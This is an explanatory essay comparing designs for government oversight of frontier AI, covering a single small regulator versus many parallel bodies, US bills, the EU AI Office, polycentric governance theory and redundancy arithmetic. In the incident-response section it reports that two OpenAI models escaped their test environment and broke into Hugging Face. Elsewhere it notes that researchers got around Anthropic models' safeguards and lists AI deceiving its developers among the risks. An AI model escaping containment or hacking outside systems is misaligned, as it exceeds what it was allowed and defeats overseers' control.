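# Whether AI oversight should begin with a minimal core institution or many parallel bodies

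## One small institution or many bodies: what is being decided

AI oversight is the work governments do to find out what developers of advanced AI are building, judge how dangerous it is, and make the developers act on that judgement. The United States, the European Union and several other governments have begun some of this work. Most have not yet decided which institutions should do it.

One proposal is to start with a single small institution that holds a few powers over a few companies, and to extend it as the need becomes clear. The other is to rely on many regulators working in parallel, each under its own law, including the agencies that already supervise banks or medical devices, the US states, and the national authorities of EU countries. The proposals differ in several ways at once, and someone who objects to one difference may accept the others, though people who argue about this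 often treat the two as plain opposites.

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which can write software, do research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Building one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so few companies try. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. The dangers it discusses include large-scale cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and systems that deceive their own developers.

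Although there are so few firms, they are hard to inspect in practice. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain why from experience (Nguyen was chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute, NIST). An outside examiner sees a model only if the company agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Most of the people who could test such a system competently work for the companies. The tests also lack a settled scientific basis. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Results come without any stated uncertainty, and a certificate issued in March is little use for a system that its maker has altered by May.

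Examiners also need to look at more than the model itself. Companies connect models to other software, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model that reasons before it answers does better on many tasks when it gets more computing time. An examiner who gives it little time may miss what it can do with a lot. The examining body would also have to keep secrets, since early access to every company's models would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. All of this is expensive, and the US government has spent little on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

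### Six functions

Whichever institutions oversee AI, someone has to decide who is covered, get information, test systems, set standards, enforce them, and respond to incidents.

It is hard to decide what an AI law should cover, and the choice affects which institutions are suited to enforce it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, about two weeks before the veto, OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model and a much smaller model, o1-mini. Although o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law should cover companies, for example those that spend more than a set sum each year on AI research, and should put less weight on models or uses. A rule that covers a few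 large companies suits one specialised supervisor, while a rule that covers uses, such as AI in hiring or in hospitals, falls naturally to the regulators who already oversee employers and hospitals.

The same two writers think that regulation's main task for now is arguably to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, because experts still disagree about which risks are real and how to measure them. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, can demand information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The United States has relied on companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to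 a model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

People often treat testing and standard-setting as one job. A test produces a result, such as that a model broke into a practice network in four out of ten attempts. A standard sets which results are acceptable and what the company must do when it gets a bad one. Nguyen and colleagues want separate organisations with separate budgets to do the two jobs, and they don't want AI companies to fund the standard-setting. They warn of what happened in finance, where issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis as a result.

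Governments now differ most on enforcement. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the United States, six companies have promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

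Incident response requires learning quickly that something has gone wrong and having someone with the authority to act. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office had existed for some time, but its enforcement powers were still a few weeks away.

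### Number, breadth and order

The six functions need not all belong to one institution, and much of the debate is about how to divide them. It involves three separate choices: how many bodies there should be, how broad their mandates should be, and what governments should build first.

Fragmentation means that several bodies regulate one issue, whether or not they coordinate. The term is neutral, and whether fragmentation does harm depends on how the mandates fit together. Overlap means that two or more bodies have authority over the same firm or activity. A jurisdictional gap is a risk or activity that no body has the authority, or accepts the duty, to oversee. Overlaps and gaps can exist side by side. For example, three regulators might all examine the software a bank uses to approve loans while none examines the company that supplies the underlying model. Polycentric governance is a form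 of fragmentation in which many independent centres of decision adjust to one another under some shared rules. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the term to American metropolitan areas in 1961.

Several bodies can also divide the work instead of duplicating it. For example, an institute might test models while a ministry issues fines. This is very different from two ministries fining the same company for the same act, although both arrangements involve two bodies.

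The breadth of a body's mandate depends on how many firms it supervises, which risks it may examine, and what it may do about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that under too broad a mandate, a government with few technical experts would spread them over systems that pose no unusual danger. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear while nobody examines the effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. Both can be right, because a narrow body may do its work well and still lack the political support to keep its budget.

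Two plans that end with the same oversight system can differ sharply in the order they build it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 a standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of release in the United States once the process had proved effective. A government could instead take the power to stop a dangerous model before it has a settled way of judging which models are dangerous. Starting by gathering information avoids rules based on guesses, but it leaves a period when officials may see a danger and have no power to stop it. How much that matters depends on how long the period lasts, and AI capabilities are changing within months.

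Separating the three choices shows that a central body can have a small staff and a long legal reach, although people often assume it must be large. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers arrived, and those powers reach companies outside Europe that offer their models there. CAISI is also small, but it has almost no power to compel anyone.

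Many bodies can also coordinate without a central institution. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. No federal statute required them to converge. Cihon, Maas and Kemp's *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* likewise allows that international institutions can organise themselves without a centre.

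Similar statutes are weaker evidence of coordination than they look, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of two states that adopt the same computing threshold but count differently. One might include the computing power used to make synthetic training data, and the other might not. The same model could then be covered by the law in only one of the states. States also have to coordinate how officials apply the rules, and the wording of a statute reveals little about that.

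### Four designs

Most proposals come close to one of four designs, which the three choices tell apart.

| Design | Number of bodies | Breadth of mandate | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal core | One | Narrow: a few developers, a short list of powers | The core, which lawmakers extend later |
| Comprehensive agency | One | Broad: a whole field | Everything together |
| Existing regulators only | Many | Each keeps to its own sector | Nothing new; old bodies apply old powers to AI |
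| Core with satellites | One centre and several others | Narrow at the centre, broad across the whole | Usually the centre, with links to the others |

Hassabis proposes a minimal core institution modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates US securities brokers under government supervision. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin took a similar approach in Congress. The first version of their FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, concentrated audits and incident reports on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

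Some legal scholars have supported a comprehensive agency. Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that a federal agency should approve certain kinds of algorithm before anyone may sell them, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The British government chose to rely on existing regulators instead. In its 2023 white paper on AI, it asked the regulators of finance, health, competition and data protection to apply a common set of principles, and it declined to create a new regulator.

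In a core with satellites, one central body does the work that would be wasteful to repeat, such as testing the same model, and other bodies act on the results in their own fields. Nguyen and colleagues favour something close to this: shared testing tools, a neutral source of standards, and evaluators in government, universities and charities who use both. The EU's AI Act creates this structure in law, with the AI Office at the centre and national authorities around it. In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would make states the satellites. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls their planned SAFE AI Act a floor and not a ceiling, meaning that states could add stricter rules but could not fall below the federal ones.

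The designs overlap. A minimal core always operates alongside other bodies, because courts, consumer agencies and state governments remain when Congress creates a new office. In a core with satellites, someone designs the links between the bodies in advance. A minimal core that grows for twenty years may also become a comprehensive agency, which some of its supporters hope for and others fear.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

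The United States has no federal statute that sets binding safety rules for frontier AI. It has CAISI, the companies' voluntary promises and the three state laws. CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, lacks a permanent head. States have kept legislating despite President Trump's warning not to, the Associated Press reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three serious bills, before Congress or in draft, that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws standing. In the EU, the central body is ahead of the national ones. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August, but by March only eight member states had told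 the Commission which national office would be their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025. 高 adds that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Internationally, a body to monitor AI safety is still a proposal. Finland and Norway lead the call for one, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU backs, but Washington opposes international regulation, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

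## How a small central institution would work

The United States already has a small central body for frontier AI, CAISI, which is part of NIST. Most of the American plans of 2026 would either strengthen it or put a new body beside it. CAISI has had a bad year. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, according to Taiwan's TechNews in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. By November CAISI's staff were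 reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The plans and their legal status

None of the plans below is law. The measure in force is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It only asks companies for early access to their models and expressly creates no mandatory licence, as the law firm HSF Kramer explained in *License to Model* (2026).

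In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and fund it, and then to require that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not block a release.

A second group of plans copies FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, first proposed this in April. Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO", and Hassabis argued for it in July. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These proposals gave few details of how the body would run. Thomas (2026) supplies them in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

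The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that federal officials set the standards and examine each developer from the start. Private verifiers would help later, if a market for them develops.

Congress has its own version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors from both parties introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9925. It relies on private verifiers from the start and has a new Under Secretary of Commerce license them. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic cosponsor, proposed revisions in November, but the provisions described here are from the July text.

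| Design | Status | Who is covered | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | The most capable models, by a threshold still to be set | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | Nobody; the developer decides | Congress |
| FINRA-style body, as Thomas designs it | Scholar's proposal; Google, Hassabis and Bessent back versions of it | Any developer with a model of 10^26 operations or more | The body's own staff | The body before release; its government supervisor afterwards | A levy on companies that sell computing power |
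| ARI's framework | Advocacy group's proposal | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year spent on training | Government examiners, later joined by private verifiers | The government for 72 hours, then a court | Government, with developers paying for private verifiers through a public fund |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill in House committee | More than 10^26 operations, with added duties for richer firms | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest firms only | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days and then 90 | Developers pay the verifiers and a registration fee |

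The table leaves out the SAFE AI Act because its sponsors have published an outline and not a bill.

The FRONTIER Act is a minimal core cut from a broader bill. In June its sponsors circulated that bill, a draft Great American AI Act, which would have written CAISI into law, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Seven weeks later the sponsors had dropped those three parts and kept the oversight provisions, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

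The FRONTIER Act may make the institution itself too small. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the Under Secretary has to write the rules for companies' safety plans, license the verifiers and define when a changed model counts as new, yet the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. A separate bill from the House Science Committee (2026) covers the organisation in more detail, directing the Commerce Department to open a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days of enactment.

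### Whom it covers and what it can see

Most of these designs cover developers that have trained a model with about 10^26 operations or more, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market have reached. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, as o1-mini showed, and the designs correct for this differently. ARI adds a test of the firm's spending. Thomas leaves out spending because he wants startups that train large models to have a voice in the rules, but he would let the supervisor designate any firm that has plainly arranged itself to avoid coverage. He would not let the industry body change the threshold, because its members vote on the rules and so have an interest in deciding who else gets a vote.

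The FRONTIER Act covers developers based on computing power and sets their duties based on revenue and spending. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A firm that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. A firm with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must have a licensed verifier monitor it continuously.

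The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and to take account of gains in efficiency, but it allows the Under Secretary only to raise them. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so the models most likely to escape oversight are capable ones trained with less computing, and only Congress could extend the bill to cover them. ARI's regulator could adjust the threshold as it becomes less reliable, and would eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

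Once an institution knows which firms it supervises, it needs to examine them. ARI borrows its approach from the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. Some examiners would test the models and others would study the company's safety practices. ARI wants both because each catches failures that the other misses. Testing can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it, while an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test.

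ARI also wants early warning about AI that does AI research. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports that include the share of their computing power going to autonomous research, and would report any material change within four business days. ARI bases this on the SEC's system of quarterly and event-driven reports from listed companies. It argues that if AI speeds up research enough, models will improve too fast for any fixed schedule of updates to standards. OpenAI shares the concern and wants certified assessors to measure progress towards self-improving AI and report it to CAISI.

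All these plans cover more than a model's release. A company can use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, so the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

OpenAI's release check has a deliberate weakness. CAISI would work to a legal deadline, and if it ran out of time, staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that such a check binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. At its present budget, CAISI could not do much. OpenAI's answer is to delay the requirement until CAISI has the experts and equipment. That protects companies from a slow regulator, but it also means the requirement may never take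 effect if Congress doesn't fund CAISI properly.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies write their own safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for them. The verifier then decides whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable if, after mitigation, the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each.

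That definition may permit more than it seems to. A model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $100 million, and a widely used model could easily bring its users more than that. On the simplest reading, it passes. A verifier could weigh rare disasters more heavily, but the definition doesn't specify by how much.

ARI would have the government set the standards, with industry advising. Each new set could be stricter than the last but not weaker. Congress would set the list of risks that every framework must cover: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. The regulator could add risks to the list but not remove them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* justifies this approach by saying that over the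 past two years the three leading labs have all retreated from or sidestepped their safety promises, and that no outside rule held them to those promises.

The plans differ most over who may stop a model. OpenAI's plan would leave every release decision to the developer, which would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. ARI's plan would let named senior officials immediately halt a model's development, internal use or sale. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

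The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to issue provisional and final orders. A provisional order can rest on a preliminary judgement and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff, but can overrule the advice.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order emergency action in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Congress could not sensibly pass both this bill and the FRONTIER Act as written. The FRONTIER Act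 would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

### The self-regulatory model, step by step

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government supervisor. Congress has used such bodies for securities, futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. Thomas describes how an AI version would work from start to finish.

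Congress would first make membership compulsory. Developers above the threshold would have to obey the body's rules, and most would also vote for its board. Foreign companies could not vote. Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese firm help write rules for models in the United States, and foreign nationals could not get the security clearances that some tests require.

Members then elect some of the board. Thomas prefers elections to giving each firm a seat, since elected governors have more trouble pushing a rule that helps a single company. Independent governors, who have no material business relationship with any member, should outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

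A committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates for independent governor. Each candidate would then need a majority of the sitting independents and a majority of the industry governors, counted separately. On a board the size of FINRA's, that means at least seven of the 12 independents and six of the 10 industry governors. The industry governors could therefore block a candidate they considered hostile, and the independents could block one they considered too close to the companies. The supervisor could veto a successful candidate. Terms would be staggered and longer than four years, and only the board could remove a member, so the president could not dismiss one.

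The first board cannot elect itself. Thomas suggests that Congress name the independent members in the statute or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, government, civil society and politics. The first board would hire the staff and approve the first rules, so this initial choice could matter more than the careful procedure for later elections.

Technical staff, some on loan from the companies, draft the rules. The board approves them, but no rule takes effect until the supervisor agrees. Courts require the supervisor's approval because Congress may not hand lawmaking to a private group without a government agency in control. In case the body does as little as possible, Thomas proposes letting the supervisor request a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write the rule itself if the body's answer is inadequate. Companies would rather draft a rule themselves than have the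 supervisor write it, so in theory the supervisor would seldom have to do so.

Separate enforcement staff would then examine the companies' work, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, and only the few cases they couldn't settle would go to a formal hearing. The company could appeal a decision to the board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would keep the power to impose suspensions and large fines for serious violations.

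Thomas would build the supervisor out of CAISI. Its evaluators would leave NIST and become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, while its standards work would stay at NIST. He finds fault with all the alternatives he considers, including the SEC, which the Bessent plan reportedly names. The SEC knows how to supervise self-regulatory bodies but lacks the technical experts and security clearances to judge biological or cyber risks.

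Thomas has the industry body's enforcement staff test models, but he also makes pre-release evaluation a core task of the new supervisor. Both could test the same model, and he doesn't settle whose result would count.

### Who pays, and how the powers grow

Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost about $1 million a year. At that price, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. He would fund the industry body from a levy on companies that sell computing power. The levy would be a percentage of spending on computing power, with upper and lower limits set by statute. Those companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, including users of foreign models that run on American hardware, so no single developer's money would dominate the budget.

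OpenAI's proposal would have Congress fund the institution and would copy the flexible hiring rules of CHIPS for America, the government's semiconductor programme. The FRONTIER Act lets the largest developers choose and pay their own verifiers. This creates a conflict of interest, and the Act leaves the safeguards against it largely to regulations. ARI's version routes developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, caps the share of income a verifier can earn from any one developer, and requires verifiers to rotate.

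Supporters of a minimal core expect it to grow, but their plans for growth differ. OpenAI would add duties one at a time, each with the staff and money to carry it out. Thomas proposes starting without Congress. The president could sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets companies cooperate for national defence without breaking competition rules. The body would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government would buy only from developers that followed them. A later statute would make membership compulsory.

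ARI plans for outside work to grow around a permanent government core. In the first phase, the government carries out every examination. In the second, each developer also hires an accredited private verifier for each type of risk. In the third, the developer picks one verifier and the government assigns another. Each risk moves to the next phase separately, and only after the regulator certifies that enough competent verifiers exist. Government examiners keep a share of the work throughout so that they stay skilled enough to check the private ones. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

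The FRONTIER Act has the least room to grow. Its Under Secretary can write rules within a narrow field and can cover fewer firms by raising the thresholds, but can't cover a new kind of company or harm unless Congress passes another law. Franklin and Obernolte have presented this narrowness as a virtue because it spares startups.

### One model under two designs

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and plans to release it on 1 June. Suppose also that the laws have been in force for several years. Over the past three years the company has earned $12 billion and spent $15 billion on AI development, so it belongs to the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

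On 2 May, thirty days before release, the FRONTIER Act requires nothing new. The company's verifier is already working and can ask for any document or system it needs. But it reports at least every six months on the company's safety arrangements as a whole, and doesn't approve individual models. On 20 May the verifier finds that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and that the company's safeguards are easy to bypass.

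If the verifier regards this as a serious deficiency but not an imminent catastrophe, it must report to the company and the Under Secretary within seven days, by 27 May. The company then has until 3 June to describe its planned fixes, and the verifier has until 10 June to give an opinion on them. The company must send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by 17 June.

By then the model has been on sale for more than two weeks. The company had to publish a report on its capabilities and risk assessments by 1 June, and it could face fines of up to $1 million a day if the release broke its own safety framework. Nothing else in these steps prevents or delays the release. The Under Secretary can demand another assessment and may write rules that require some fixes, so the bill's strength here depends on regulations that nobody has written. If the verifier had found the problem on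 2 May, the last deadline would have fallen on 30 May, two days before release.

The case moves much faster if the verifier thinks the risk is both imminent and catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The verifier must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 23 May. On 25 May, the Secretary could issue a provisional order barring the company from releasing the model or even using it internally. The order would last until 9 July unless a final order replaced it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to the federal district court in Washington. Defying the order would cost the company up to $10 million a day.

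Under Thomas's design, the company would have met the regulator earlier. A model must pass the body's safety tests both before the company uses it internally and before it goes on sale. If testers make the same discovery on 20 May, the model fails and isn't released on 1 June. The company can repair the safeguards and have the model retested, or appeal the result in stages, but it loses sales in the meantime. Thomas puts no time limit on the tests or the appeals, so a slow or overcautious body could hold up a harmless model for months.

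The designs differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model goes on sale if the Secretary does not act, and OpenAI's blueprint has a similar default. Under Thomas's plan, the model stays in the laboratory if the tester does not act. Which default is better depends on how bad a dangerous release would be compared with a needless delay, and on whether the regulator has enough staff to work quickly. With too few testers, dangerous models could be released under the first default and safe ones held back under the second.

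The FRONTIER Act's requirements would also depend on the company's finances. Suppose a startup with $40 million in revenue has spent $600 million over three years and trained an identical model. The Act would make it publish a report and disclose incidents, and the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. But the startup would not have to hire a verifier, so the outsider who found the problem on 20 May would not have been there. Thomas's body would test the startup's model the same way as the larger company's.

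### The case for starting here

The best reason to begin with one institution is that engineers are scarce. If five agencies shared the ten engineers that CAISI's budget could pay for, each would have two, and each pair would need access to the same few models. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and says that at this scale the government could run assessments faster and more independently than a private assessment industry, which doesn't yet exist. ARI agrees that this holds today but expects the work to outgrow any government team, however good.

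It is harder to argue that these plans would be fast. An institution that already has its staff, powers and tests can act quickly, but building one takes time. If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. Even if the first verifier got its licence that same day, the largest developers would have until the end of June 2028 to hire one. Thomas's voluntary body might open sooner, but it would have no power over a company that refused to join.

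Supporters also point to what the government did in June 2026, when it had no such institution with legal powers. Within about ten days of the executive order, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the newly released public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, and describes the ban as the first use of American export controls directly on a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

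The legal basis was weak. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when it happens inside the country. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that someone with access to a chatbot could only receive outputs it hadn't yet produced, and that the export-control bureau has said potential access doesn't count as an export. The government could have tried to list the models themselves as controlled goods, though in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden administration's rule that would have created a category for model weights.

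Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI complied but said that this should not become the normal way to release models. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff.

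A commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary order was working as an involuntary system of advance approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes much the same complaint about the testing framework that the administration completed in August. The White House would not disclose what was in the framework or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether a participating company could share its model with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

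By the end of July the government had lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The companies may have fixed the problems, or the problems may have been smaller than officials feared. Outsiders can't judge which, because there were no published criteria or written findings.

Thomas takes the episode as an argument for building a proper institution, but it supports his case for clear rules better than his case for one body. A small central office, CAISI, already existed in June, and its lack of legal authority was part of the trouble. Decision-making was also highly centralised, in the White House and one department. Several regulators with published criteria and a duty to give reasons might have treated Anthropic and OpenAI more predictably than a single office that had neither.

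The FRONTIER Act would replace improvised restrictions imposed on grounds of imminent catastrophe with an order that states its reasons, expires on a known date and comes with a right to a hearing. It would not necessarily stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again for some other reason.

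## How oversight by many bodies is supposed to work

The unexplained restrictions on AI models in June 2026 came from a single centre of power. Supporters of parallel bodies expect any such centre to make mistakes that nobody else can correct. Their theory comes from political science research by Vincent and Elinor Ostrom on how independent authorities can produce order without a higher authority, and by Martin Landau and Jonathan Bendor on how duplicate authorities can catch each other's errors.

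### Order without a superior

Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote their 1961 article against reformers who wanted to merge the many local governments of each American metropolitan area into one. The reformers saw overlapping jurisdictions as chaotic and duplicate services as wasteful. In *Polycentricity* (1972), Ostrom replies that similar agencies can serve different communities. The FBI and a town's police, for instance, both investigate crimes but don't necessarily do the same work.

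Ostrom gives the market as an example of a polycentric order, because nobody commands the traders but property and contract law binds them all. He sees two faults in a monocentric order, where one office has the final power to make, enforce and change the rules. The leaders depend on what their subordinates tell them, and subordinates slant their reports to please the leaders. Nobody can hold the top office to the law, also because that office controls enforcement.

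Ostrom thought that many centres only sometimes work better than one. The 1961 article said a polycentric system is efficient only if each unit matches the scale of the effects it deals with, units cooperate where joint work would benefit them, and they have a way to settle conflicts. By 1972 he thought the article had neglected the shared rules. He added that new participants must be free to enter, and that participants need a reason to enforce the rules and must be able to change a rule that has stopped working.

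AI only partly meets the condition about scale. A state can deal with a chatbot that gives local teenagers dangerous advice, but it can do little alone about a model that helps someone abroad make a pathogen. In the United States, courts can settle conflicts between regulators, and Congress can end a conflict by overriding state laws (preemption), but regulators decide whether to cooperate.

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague, tested the theory on police forces in the 1970s. Her teams compared similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and other cities, some under a large central department and some under small ones. They found no case in which the large department did better across their indicators. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, they found that departments rarely provided the same services to the same residents. Areas were more efficient when many separate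 forces did direct work such as patrol, and when only a few organisations supplied support such as radio communications and crime laboratories.

A similar division might suit AI. Testing a model, like running a crime laboratory, needs expensive equipment and rare experts, while hearing complaints and bringing cases is more like patrol. But residents see the work of a bad police force every week and can complain, vote or move away, while nobody learns from daily experience which regulator is bad at preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Much of the later evidence also comes from settings unlike AI. Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, notes that researchers often study water and marine systems, where the decision-makers share one river basin or ecosystem.

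### What a second examiner is worth

Ostrom defended overlap between bodies that do different things, and Landau defended it even between bodies that do the same thing. Landau's 1969 essay making this case opens with an airliner whose rudder was damaged. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane, which Landau calls "a very redundant system". Bendor's *Parallel Systems*, as quoted by the blog Farnam Street, uses the example of a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred.

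The same arithmetic applies to regulators. If n bodies examine a model independently, each has probability p of missing a danger, and any one of them can raise the alarm, then they all miss the danger with probability p^n. Three bodies that each miss 30% of dangers together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A single body that misses only 10% does worse than the three together.

This calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose that a fraction β of each body's misses comes from a cause that misleads all of them at once, such as a false company report. The shared cause then operates with probability βp. Each body's other misses have probability (1 − β)p and are independent, so all n bodies make one together with probability ((1 − β)p)^n. The total is:

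βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

(The sum counts twice the rare case where both things happen, which changes the figures here by less than a percentage point.)

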